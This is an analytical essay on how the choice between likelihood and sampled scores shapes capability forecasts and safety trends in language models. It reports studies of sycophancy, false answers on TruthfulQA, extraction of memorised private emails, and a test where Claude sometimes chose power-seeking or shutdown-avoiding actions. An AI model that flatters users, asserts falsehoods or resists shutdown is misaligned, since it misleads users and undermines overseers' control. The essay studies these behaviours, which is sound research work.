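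The second step, from loss to accuracy, is harder. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test really depends on the loss, *L*, as

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(10(*L* − 1)))

and that the large model will have a loss of exactly 1, which gives an accuracy of 62.5%. If the first step predicts a loss 0.5% too low, the forecast rises only to 63.4%. But suppose the forecaster places the middle of the S-curve at a loss of 1.1 instead of 1. The forecast is then 79.8%, more than 17 points too high.

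If the small models all have losses between 1.4 and 1.6, the two curves are easy to confuse. They differ by at most 2.2 points over that range, and on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves accuracy by about 1.4 points. The small models are on the flat part of the curve, so their scores contain little information about where the steep part begins.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* describes one way round this. The researchers related compute to loss using 85 small models trained under controlled conditions. Those models were too weak for the second step, relating loss to accuracy, so the researchers fitted the S-curve to 35 published base models with up to 70 billion parameters. The forecast therefore assumes that loss and accuracy are related in the same way in all these model families. Lourie's team had found exceptions, in which models with the same loss scored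 differently depending on their training text.

Free generation is also harder to predict because it is often unclear which loss to use. A programming task, unlike a multiple-choice question, has countless correct answers, so there is no single one to score. Krajewski and colleagues point out that the published two-step methods give little guidance for code or exact-match answers. Most researchers have avoided the problem. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, none of the 46 tasks in a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues were generative. The social simulation study also used only fixed options, on the grounds that likelihood-based scaling is well defined for them.

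### Predicting the score directly

A forecaster can also leave out the loss and fit the score directly to compute. Krajewski and colleagues compared two direct formulas with a pair of two-step methods. One direct formula is the simple power law they had fitted to average accuracy, and the other is more flexible and lets the trend bend once. All four methods used models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

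| Method | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error | *R*² on the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, power law with one bend | 2.7% | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

The researchers blame compounding, in which the second step amplifies errors from the first. They write that the two-step methods often fit the smaller models better but still forecast worse. In their averages, however, both two-step methods also had a lower *R*² on the models used for fitting. At least part of the problem may be that neither a straight line nor an S-curve described the relationship between loss and accuracy very well.

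The comparison also has little bearing on generated answers. The paper describes these figures as averages over all twelve of its benchmarks, but for both direct methods they match the averages over just five (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). All five are multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood. Whether two-step forecasts do worse than direct ones on generated answers therefore remains open.

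The paper does report how well the direct formulas forecast written answers:

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Simple power law | Power law with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solutions to maths problems | 5.6 points (9.7%) | 8.1 points (13.9%) |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers | 2.6 points (6.2%) | 4.2 points (10.1%) |
| WebQS | Short factual answers | 1.7 points (7.3%) | 0.3 points (1.5%) |
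| HumanEval | Programs | 1.7 points (5.1%) | 2.9 points (8.3%) |
| LBPP | Harder programs | 1.5 points (13.4%) | 0.7 points (6.7%) |

The simple power law's errors average 2.6 points on these five benchmarks, compared with 1.5 on the six multiple-choice tests, so written answers were harder to predict but still predictable. The largest error was on GSM8K, where scores in earlier studies had stayed flat and then risen.

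Krajewski and colleagues also excluded models from these forecasts if they scored close to guessing, or close to zero on written answers. The formula can therefore predict how a score will continue once it has begun to rise, but it was not tested on predicting when the rise will begin, which is the question raised by emergent abilities. Slice-and-Sandwich attempts to predict this for multiple-choice tests. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

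### Separating models from questions

Truong and colleagues use item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *z*, and a discrimination, *d*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a right answer is an S-shaped function of *d*(θ − *z*). They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A forecaster can extend that line to calculate the expected score on any question whose difficulty is known.

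They tested this on the DataDecide models, using 6,612 checkpoints and ten multiple-choice benchmarks with 37,682 questions. They estimated the questions' difficulty from models trained on five of the 25 text collections. For the other 20 collections, the method used answers to only 50 questions per benchmark to predict which of two collections would give the better model at 1 billion parameters. The researchers measured how often these predictions were right, not how far the predicted scores were from the real ones.

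When it used the correct option's probability, the method matched the traditional two-step forecast on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It showed no useful trend on the remaining three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models.

A separate experiment tested the method on generated answers. Twelve models answered 120 questions up to 2,500 times each, and the method estimated pass-at-*k* from 50 answers per question. Using the success rate among those 50 works badly for hard questions. If a model's true rate is 0.5%, it has a 78% chance of failing all 50 times, which gives a predicted pass-at-1,000 of zero when the true figure is 99%. Estimating a single ability for the model from all the questions together gave pass-at-*k* curves closer to the real ones for nearly every model and benchmark,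 though the researchers had removed questions that models almost never solved.

Abilities estimated on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, also predicted results on the 2025 edition. But in this part of the study, Truong and colleagues varied the number of attempts, not the training compute. They never used abilities estimated from likelihoods to predict generated answers, although the same framework would allow it.

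Bu and colleagues extend their law from loss to accuracy by first transforming the score to

log((accuracy − *a*) ÷ (1 − accuracy))

where *a* is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a four-option test, 30% becomes −2.6, 50% becomes −0.7 and 90% becomes 1.9. The transformation stretches both flat ends of an S-curve, so that a power law can fit it. Most of their benchmarks are multiple-choice, but they also report regular curves for generated answers to factual questions in models of 1.5 to 8 billion active parameters. They give precise forecast errors for loss and perplexity and none for accuracy, so it is impossible to say whether their law predicts written answers better than the simple power law does.

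### How often the laws fail

Successful forecasts tend to come from families of models that were all trained the same way. In the mixed published data that Lourie's team examined, only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear law.

The laws can fail even when one laboratory trains all the models. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, accuracy rose more than ten points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks. The power law fitted those eight well, but scores on maths and code stayed at chance because C4 contains too little of either. A developer who had seen only those models might have concluded that code generation does not improve with compute, when the models had seen too little code in training.

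A reference solution's likelihood contains no information about the many wrong answers a model might write. These answers can therefore weaken the link between likelihood and score, as the wrong options on multiple-choice tests can.

### What training after pretraining changes

Nearly all these laws describe models that have only been pretrained. Developers then train models further, first on examples of good responses and increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Krajewski and colleagues warn that this later training can change accuracy in ways their formula does not cover.

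A model's success rate can rise sharply when it learns to write better reasoning. Suppose a base model writes sound reasoning on a problem 10% of the time. It answers correctly 90% of the time after sound reasoning and 5% of the time after unsound reasoning, so it succeeds on 13.5% of attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the share of sound reasoning to 80%, the success rate rises to 73%. The model's loss on ordinary text need not improve, because that text may contain nothing like the reasoning the model now writes.

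In this example, the base model would have a 94.5% chance of solving the problem at least once in 20 attempts. A base model's pass-at-*k* for a large *k* may therefore predict its performance after reinforcement learning better than its first attempt or its loss does. The obvious experiment would be to give a series of base models identical further training and plot their written scores against their original loss, but none of these forecasting studies does this. Bu and colleagues cite research that found S-shaped scaling laws for reinforcement learning compute, so a full forecast may need to treat pretraining and reinforcement learning separately.

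### Loss and capability since 2022

The question became more pressing in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in AI comes mainly from better prediction of text, and that other methods mostly use the intelligence this produces. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it.

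METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the losses of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year until February 2026, then at a rate of 17% a year.

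Small changes in loss add up over a long text. A drop of 0.156 per token makes a 100-token passage about six million times more probable. If success meant reproducing a reference word for word, scores on generated answers should have risen sharply. Real tasks accept many answers, so the effect on their scores has to be measured.

Some evidence suggests that lower loss led to better work. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. However, these models all belong to one series, and their later training also changed over the same period.

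Written work can improve a lot while loss hardly changes, as the earlier years show. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as METR's line implies for the whole period from 2022 to early 2026, so the loss of OpenAI's base models probably changed little between GPT-4 and 2026. In those years, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in February 2026. At the old rate, loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 between those two models.

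nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread with later additions, finds that OpenAI's progress on this index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Epoch AI also sees an acceleration when reasoning models arrived, but cautions that developers began using more compute to generate answers in the same months. Another of its measures, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

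Likelihood may measure only part of what determines a written answer. In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that reasoning before an answer does not lower perplexity.

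The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but two capability indices, Epoch AI's and one called MCI, showed no matching break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's proposed explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models with the same loss could then score very differently once both reason at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

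The scales used may also obscure a connection between loss and benchmark scores. An index of benchmark scores has no natural unit, so a straight line on it does not guarantee steady progress by any other measure. For loss, 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that nobody knows how low it can go on a given text, and small drops may matter more as models approach that limit. If the limit were 0.6, a drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would be about half of the reduction that was still possible.

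The break in the loss trend may also be mostly specific to OpenAI. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated improvements at once. This fits the long flat stretch after GPT-4. It would also help explain why indices of the best models from any company showed no such break, since one developer can catch up in pretraining without speeding up the field as a whole.

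## What the choice of score does to claims about safety trends

Safety researchers plot unwanted behaviour against model scale because a behaviour that fades as models grow may need little work, while one that strengthens may require new safeguards for the next model. But the published trends are based on different kinds of scores, and scoring the same models another way sometimes reverses the trend.

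### False answers on TruthfulQA

In the best-known case, larger models gave fewer true answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate web text will learn these misconceptions, and that a larger model will imitate them better. The largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, while the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror."

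The models wrote full-sentence answers by greedy decoding. The researchers counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so the smallest model's answer about the mirror was true, as was "I have no comment". They judged separately whether each answer was informative. The last column of this table can be derived from the two before it.

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
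|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the share of answers that were true fell by 16.6 points, but the share that were true and uninformative fell by more, from 22.8% to 2.2%. When a GPT-3 model gave an informative answer, it was right about a fifth of the time at every size. In each of the other three model families, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 8 to 11 points higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

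One grading rule gives inverse scaling and another gives a modest improvement on the same written answers, though neither rule is wrong. The rise in false but informative answers, from 58.5% to 79.4%, should matter to anyone who might act on them. But a count that gives credit for saying nothing is weak evidence of whether larger models hold more false beliefs.

Lin and colleagues also tested the same models by likelihood. They scored a set of true and false reference answers to each question, without listing them in the prompt, and calculated the true answers' share of the total probability. Larger models again did worse. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model scored 12 points below the 125-million-parameter one, compared with 17 points below on written answers. Because the tester supplies the answers, a small model can't raise its score by writing vague ones, which suggests that vagueness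 does not fully explain why small models scored higher on written answers.

Earlier models' scores had declined with size in both formats, but Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, seemed to reverse the trend on the multiple-choice version. In later multiple-choice results that Lin and colleagues collected, scores rose with size among the largest Gopher, InstructGPT and Anthropic models. Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if given a prompt encouraging honest answers. Without that step, the scores of Anthropic's models declined with size in the same format, as GPT-3's had. Training therefore explains the rise better than format does. However, there were only three sizes per family, and the detailed results by size covered only multiple choice, so they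 don't show whether Gopher's written answers improved at the same rate.

The choice of questions exaggerated GPT-3's decline. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions by discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowers that model's score in particular. On the other 380, GPT-3's average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.28 at 175 billion. GPT-Neo/J's score still fell on these questions, from 0.38 to 0.29.

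The prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. Instructing the largest GPT-3 to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Truthfulness still fell with model size when greedy decoding was replaced by sampling at temperature 1.

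### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Much of the debate about how it scales began with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. In its tests, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with (A) and (B) as the possible answers. The score is how often the model gives the higher probability to the option that matches the user's view. Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, even in models not yet trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

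nostalgebraist found this odd, because a base model has little reason to expect that an unknown assistant will agree so strongly. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist ran one of the tests, about opinions on language research, on OpenAI's base models. They agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time, if that, and agreement did not rise with size. A commenter with access to the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7%. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

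One of the original paper's authors suggested that the score might explain the difference, because nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the sycophantic answer instead of counting how often it was the most likely answer. For example, a model that gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.55 on every question scores 55% by the average and 100% by the count. The average corresponds to sampling at temperature 1 and the count to greedy decoding.

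Nostalgebraist tested this hypothesis by recalculating the results as a count, and they hardly changed. Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is", as Anthropic had, also made little difference, moving one model from 53.7% to 56.7% and another from 53.5% to 52.6%. That leaves differences between the two companies' models, such as their training data, as the most likely explanation.

Google's models behaved more like Anthropic's. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran three of the Perez tests on PaLM. (This is Jerry Wei, not the Jason Wei of the emergent-abilities survey.) Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning also raised it, by 26.0% in the smallest model.

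Larger models may choose the option that matches the user's opinion more often simply because they are better at identifying it, rather than because they flatter more. A small model that can't follow the user's biography will choose that option about 50% of the time, and so will a model that follows the biography perfectly but ignores it. A rise from 50% can therefore reflect better reading. Asking each model which option the user would choose would help to separate better reading from flattery.

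### Margins, shifts and changed answers

Newer studies mostly use questions with a right answer and measure how often a model abandons that answer under pressure. A model does so only if the pressure shifts its preference by more than the right answer's initial lead. Suppose a small model prefers the right answer by 1.0 in log-probability, and a user's claim reduces that lead by 1.2. The small model then changes its answer. A larger model starts with a lead of 3.0 that falls by 1.6, so it keeps its answer. The larger model is less sycophantic when measured by changed answers but more sycophantic when measured by the shift in likelihood.

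*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters under 13 kinds of pressure, ranging from expert claims to bribes. As base models grew, the correct answer's initial lead in log-probability increased, but the models also became slightly more sensitive to pressure. In instruction-tuned models, the lead grew faster and sensitivity fell. The raw shift under pressure needs to be read with some caution because more confident models generally have larger differences in log-probability, so the study also measured the shift relative to the spread of each model's own leads.

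A false claim from an expert changed 55% of answers on average, while the same claim from a very unsure user changed 17%. A scaling curve for "sycophancy" that pools these kinds of pressure would depend partly on which ones the test included.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares stages of training in 13 models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also checks whether the most probable option letter matches the letter the model writes under greedy decoding. The two matched in at least 98.5% of cases for nearly every model and dataset. The exceptions were two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. So when the whole answer is one letter, the choice between likelihood and greedy generation hardly matters, but what the tester calculates from the probabilities does.

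Post-training made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up two to twenty times larger. The trained models therefore changed their answers less often when the question came with a wrong suggestion, although the suggestion shifted their preferences at least as much. However, "I think the answer is X" changed 61% to 100% of the trained models' correct answers when the user said it after the model had answered, compared with 12% to 52% when it came before the question.

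Yao and colleagues think much of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from arises because studies tested different settings. Deferring to a claim in the prompt already occurs in base models, whereas giving in to an objection mostly comes from later training. This explanation is convincing for studies whose settings differed, but it can't account for the dispute between Perez's team and nostalgebraist, who got different results from the same kind of single-question test on base models. The effect of size is also unsettled. In checks on models of up to 72 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues found larger base models only a little firmer, while De Marez and colleagues found clear gains over a lower range of sizes.

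### The neutral question

Many sycophancy scores subtract how often the model agrees when the user shows no preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested how much this baseline matters by sampling yes-or-no answers from 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna. The score was the change in agreement when the user added "right?" to a statement of the choice. The trend is over release order within model families, not model size.

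| Neutral question | Agreement with the neutral question | Average effect of "right?" | Correlation of the effect with release order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | −7.1 points | −0.50 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | −1.4 points | −0.32 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | −17.0 points | −0.11 |

With the first wording, newer models increasingly resist a user who seeks confirmation. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often when the user added "right?", and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. With the third wording, there is no detectable trend (p = 0.42), because both old and new models agree less. The second wording gives a trend between these two, and that trend depends heavily on the GPT models.

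The first row does not show that sycophancy is disappearing. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh suggests that newer models may have learned to resist a particular wording.

### Bias and personality tests

There is much less evidence on how the choice of score affects measurements of bias. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told models that they were, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, then compared their MMLU scores in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. For Llama 3.1 8B, they graded both written answers and the option letter with the highest log-likelihood. Scores from written answers varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.020 against 0.013. If all of the extra variation were random noise, a tester would need about 2.4 times as many written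 answers as log-likelihood answers for the same precision.

That comparison covers one model, so it can't show whether the two scoring methods would give the same trend with size. In this study, the task mattered far more than the scoring method. When four models generated answers to MMLU questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons between identities were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly 36 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. When the same models generated advice on what salary to ask for, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, and the suggested salary was often lower for women.

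Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, read the probabilities that 13 models gave to the options on five-point personality questionnaires. When they reworded the prompts without changing the meaning, answers moved by roughly half a point to a full point on average. The average shift fell with size in Llama models, from 0.82 at 1 billion parameters to 0.58 at 8 billion, and it also fell in Qwen models. It rose in Ministral models, from 0.50 at 3 billion to 0.59 at 14 billion, and was greater in the larger of two Gemma models. A trait that seems to grow with model size under one prompt could easily show a different trend under another.

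### Memorised text

A model that has memorised training text may reveal private or copyrighted material. The usual test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next part exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that users can sample many times, so they may extract a passage that greedy decoding does not produce.

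In one example, the correct token ranked first at each of the first 36 positions and second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the passage. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step would reproduce the whole 50-token passage 16.2% of the time.

Only one string counts as a success, so a single pass gives its probability, and the pass-at-*k* formula converts that probability into the chance of extracting the string within any number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues confirmed the calculation by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages. They then applied it to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails in the Pythia models' training data.

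| Share of passages extracted | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.3% | 3.07% | 1.8 points | 2.4 |
| Highest rate with repeated sampling | 9.04% | 16.07% | 7.0 points | 1.8 |

Extraction rates under greedy decoding and repeated sampling both rise with model size. The gap between them widens from 7.7 to 13 percentage points, as Hayes and colleagues emphasise, so greedy decoding misses more in larger models. But the greedy rate grows faster proportionally, so greedy decoding misses a smaller share of what repeated sampling could extract. A claim that memorisation "grows faster" under one score therefore has to specify whether the growth is in percentage points or proportional.

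For users who make only a few attempts, greedy decoding can overstate the risk. With Pythia 2.8B, a user needs about 17 attempts before the share of passages they have at least an even chance of extracting reaches the greedy rate. The scores can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

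Later work on extraction uses the same approach. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also states that greedy decoding undercounts extraction and that the gap grows with model size. It cites Hayes and colleagues and one other study for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most are rare. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses, a test with 100 samples will find no cases 99.9% of the time, but a million uses will produce about ten. A tester would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

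To see how this affects a scaling trend, suppose the table's rows are four models of increasing size, each ten times as likely as the one before to show the behaviour.

| Chance per use | Chance that 100 samples show nothing | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 1,000 |

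The behaviour becomes a thousand times more common, but all four models will score zero 89% of the time. The underlying probability would rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

An average also hides how the risk is spread across prompts. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries a tiny risk, or that one prompt in 100,000 almost always produces the behaviour. The second case is worse if someone is looking for that prompt and can share it.

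### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the most dangerous prompts in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* / *n*^*b*

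Here *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *A* and *b* are fitted constants. PassUntil used the same form for success rates, with model size in place of the number of prompts.

For example, suppose −log *Q* is 8 for the top prompt in 100 (a probability of 0.03%) and 4 for the top prompt in 1,000 (1.8%). If −log *Q* keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2 for the top prompt in 10,000 (14%) and 1 for the top prompt in 100,000 (37%). We would then use a test of 1,000 prompts, in which the behaviour seldom or never appeared, to predict that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

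The behaviour in the main experiments was giving instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers mostly used the likelihood of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because sampling would have taken far more compute. They tested forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a lognormal distribution to all the prompts. The figures are average errors, converted from logarithms into factors.

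| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Lognormal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| How often prompts exceed a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 50-fold, so some of the others missed by several orders of magnitude. Underestimates are usually more dangerous for safety than overestimates, and the method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal method.

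A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the probabilities by sampling answers and checking whether the key word appeared anywhere in them. Its predictions of the worst prompt's probability were off by 0.17 on average. Three times out of four, the method correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions, one of which sought power or avoided shutdown, under many different system prompts. The average error was 0.05 overall and 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the unwanted choice the more likely one.

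These forecasts extrapolate to up to 1,000 times as many prompts, but not to larger models. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, which will not hold when attackers adapt to the model. To forecast how a rare behaviour will change in the next model, a developer would have to fit the tail at several model sizes and extrapolate those curves as well. Jones and colleagues did not attempt this.

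### Is a rising likelihood an early warning?

The argument for using likelihoods as a warning is that they can change by a factor of a thousand while every sampled score stays at zero, so a developer who sees the change has time to respond. Hayes and colleagues suggest adapting their extraction method to measure the risk of any target text, including harmful text. On memorised passages, likelihood scoring detects cases that the usual greedy test misses.

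The opposing argument is that larger models assign higher probability to almost any fluent text. On multiple-choice tests, the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. A harmful answer supplied for scoring may therefore become more likely simply because it is grammatical and on topic.

If a string's probability rises, a model sampling at temperature 1 will write that string more often, but the behaviour as a whole may not become more common. Suppose a small model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies, spread evenly over a million clumsy wordings, so each wording has a probability of one in a billion. A larger model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, spread evenly over only 1,000 well-written wordings, so each has a probability of one in ten million. A tester who scores one of those well-written answers could see its likelihood rise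 a hundredfold or more while the behaviour becomes ten times rarer.

The opposite error can also occur if a model moves towards harmful wordings that the tester didn't think of. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that scoring one specific answer misses other correct instructions. The problem is smallest when the answer is a single letter, as in many sycophancy tests, and largest for long replies.

To check that their method measured memorisation, Hayes and colleagues scored a control set of emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. Even with a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1% of the unseen passages had at least a 10% chance of appearing in the model's output, compared with more than 5% of the Enron passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) objects that this was one small test on a small model, which Hayes and colleagues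 then used to support claims about larger and better models. The criticism is fair. A stronger model is more likely to predict an unseen passage correctly, so the control has to be repeated at every model size.

For harmful behaviour, suitable controls would be a refusal and a harmless answer of similar length and style. If the harmful answer's likelihood rises no faster than the harmless one's, better fluency is probably enough to explain the rise. If it rises much faster, it is worth investigating, preferably by scoring many wordings and sampling many responses to the most worrying prompts. I would use the likelihood to decide which prompts to sample most, not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur.

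### What a trend claim should report

A claim that an unwanted behaviour grows or shrinks with scale should define the score precisely enough for someone else to calculate it. A "sycophancy" score could be an average probability, a count of first-ranked answers, a shift in log-probability or a share of changed answers. The claim should also include the full prompt, with any examples and the order of the conversation, and preferably results for several wordings.

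The decoding method matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 1%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces that probability to about 0.01%, and greedy decoding never produces that answer. A trend measured with greedy decoding may therefore be weak evidence about a product that samples.

If a behavior never appears in *n* independent samples, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, so 100 samples rule out rates above about 3% and 10,000 rule out rates above about 0.03%. Reporting this limit for each model would stop readers from mistaking a row of zeros for evidence that the rate didn't change.

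The baseline should show what a model would score by guessing, by giving noncommittal answers, or without the pressure under test. Researchers should also calculate a second score on the same models, ideally so that one score uses likelihoods and the other uses written answers to the same prompt. If the two scores disagree, researchers should include the disagreement in the headline claim.

GPT-Neo/J models answered each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions once, using greedy decoding and a standard question-and-answer prompt. True answers fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion, while answers that were both true and informative rose from 10.3% to 18.2%. A human participant scored 94% on the first measure and 87% on the second. With supplied answers, the share of probability that the models assigned to the true ones fell by 12 points, and no model did significantly better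 than chance.
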